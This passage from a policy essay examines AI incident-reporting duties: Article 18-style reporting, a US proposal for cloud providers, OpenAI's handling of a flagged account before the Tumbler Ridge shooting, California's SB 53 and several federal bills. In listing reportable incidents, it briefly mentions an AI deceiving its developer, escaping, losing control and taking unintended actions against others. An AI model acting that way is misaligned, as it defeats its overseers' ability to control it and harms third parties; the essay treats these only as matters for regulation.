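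It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The definition covers storing information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history fits this definition better than an answer the model has just written.

The Act's transparency rules don't require companies to publish how many Article 18 reports they make, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies report or whether the police find the reports useful. This makes it hard to tell from Article 18 whether a broad duty can work without a flood of reports. A new AI law should require companies to publish at least the number of reports they make.

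### The American proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting duty that would have applied before any attack took place. American cloud companies, which rent out the computers on which many developers train their models, would have had 15 days to tell the department if they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Such activity included finding software weaknesses and deceiving people into revealing passwords.

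The report would have identified the customer, given contact and payment details, and described the training run and how the customer protected its model weights. Cloud companies would also have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

The proposal addressed a gap in the state laws. None of the reports they require would reveal to officials that a criminal group was training its own hacking model. However, a cloud company usually knows how many chips a customer rents but may not know what the customer's model can do. To find out, it might have to inspect private data, which could drive honest foreign customers to competitors abroad.

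Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AI reporting requirement was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, from January 2021.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. The attacker later opened another account.

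Canadian privacy law lets companies disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but no law required OpenAI to do so. OpenAI made the decision using its own threshold, which it later relaxed. It said it would have referred the account to the police under its new rules.

The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard for when AI companies must contact the police. Federal ministers also discussed covering chatbots in online harms legislation. As of early December 2026, no duty to report dangerous users appears to be in force in Canada.

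The shooting shows that banning an account may do little to stop a determined person, including a hacker. It also shows why a company shouldn't be the only one to decide what is dangerous enough to report. But it gives limited support to a broad duty to report cybercrime, because a threat to life justifies a serious intrusion on privacy, and most cyberattacks threaten money or data rather than life.

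A duty modelled on Article 18 would suit the rare cases in which a customer plans to attack a hospital or a water system. For other attacks, an incident report without the customer's name would give the government most of what it needs, and the police could seek the name with a warrant.

### Secrets, small companies and competitors

A lower threshold would also create a collection of reports about unrepaired weaknesses, which spies and criminals would want to steal. The states' exemptions from public records laws would not protect these reports from hackers.

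Arnold and Llerena suggest that when an early report would interfere with the response to an attack, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full account afterwards. The notice would not have to describe the weakness. They would also let the government warn other companies with the same weakness, since secrecy protects nobody if attackers already know about it.

Companies could share some of this information directly with each other. In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would let developers share more information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses. That could warn other developers sooner than a report to a state agency would. But the bill is meant to make sharing easier, not to require companies to disclose their own failures.

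Another concern is the burden on smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final law set the threshold at $500 million.

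An incident report is a small burden, though. Smaller frontier developers already have this duty, and any company with the resources to train a frontier model can write a few sentences. Monitoring every training run is much more expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections OpenAI proposed might be necessary but could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar point when it opposed state requirements in 2025, writing to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

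This objection is stronger against OpenAI's request than against a lower reporting threshold, because developers would pay for monitoring every day but for reporting only after an incident. California could reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers and giving smaller ones a simple reporting form.

The last common objection is that each state might adopt different rules. For now the conflict is slight, because the three states' definitions nearly match and a developer can meet the shortest deadline. The conflict would grow if states lowered their thresholds in different ways. For example, California might add stolen weights, New York might use its rulemaking power to add near misses, and Illinois might change nothing. A single federal definition would avoid this, but federal bills have differed on whether states could require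 more.

### From one federal rule to a federal minimum

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its reporting threshold was low in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, and that catastrophic harm did not have to come from a single incident. However, the draft left out deception of the developer.

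According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would have moved the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level, with state attorneys general still able to enforce them. It would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state law.

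The FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill, followed on July 23. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented it as a risk-based national framework. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the bill would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosures, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

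A state that found the federal definition too narrow could then have done little about it. The July text also let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

Opposition to overriding state laws was strong by September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked Congress to set minimum standards and let the states go further.

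Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable political shift. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with support from both parties.

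| Proposal | What it would require | Who would oversee it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Counts stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even without harm | Commerce Department; state attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports | Would override new state laws on incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
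| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports, safety standards, and government testing before internal or public use | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments by companies | White House task force | Cannot override state law |

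The SAFE AI Act could do the most for incident reporting, depending on its details. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines mandatory incident reports and civil penalties for violations, and describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". But it does not name the events companies would have to report or set a deadline in days.

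The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an escape before anyone filed a report. They would be less likely to notice a criminal misusing a public chatbot. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which could give a victim like Hugging Face a claim even if the developer had reported promptly.

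PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another House bill, proposed in June, that would instead require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that found in testing that its model could break into hospital networks might then have to tell the government before any attack took place. This would be the earliest warning under any of the proposals, but it would not reveal that a customer had used the model in an attack.

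None of these bills is likely to change the law soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. The California Legislature begins a new session on December 7, 2026, and could act sooner, but OpenAI's request does not appear to have led to an amendment of SB 53 yet.

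For now, the White House is relying on promises. Companies signed its accord in September 2026, and the task force overseeing the accord has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, a deadline Hashim and colleagues also report. In October, the task force demanded immediate disclosure. A company that ignored this demand might lose the administration's goodwill, but neither the demand nor the accord sets a penalty for failing to disclose. Auditors might find an unreported attack, but unless a law required disclosure, the company could still decide whether to tell anyone.
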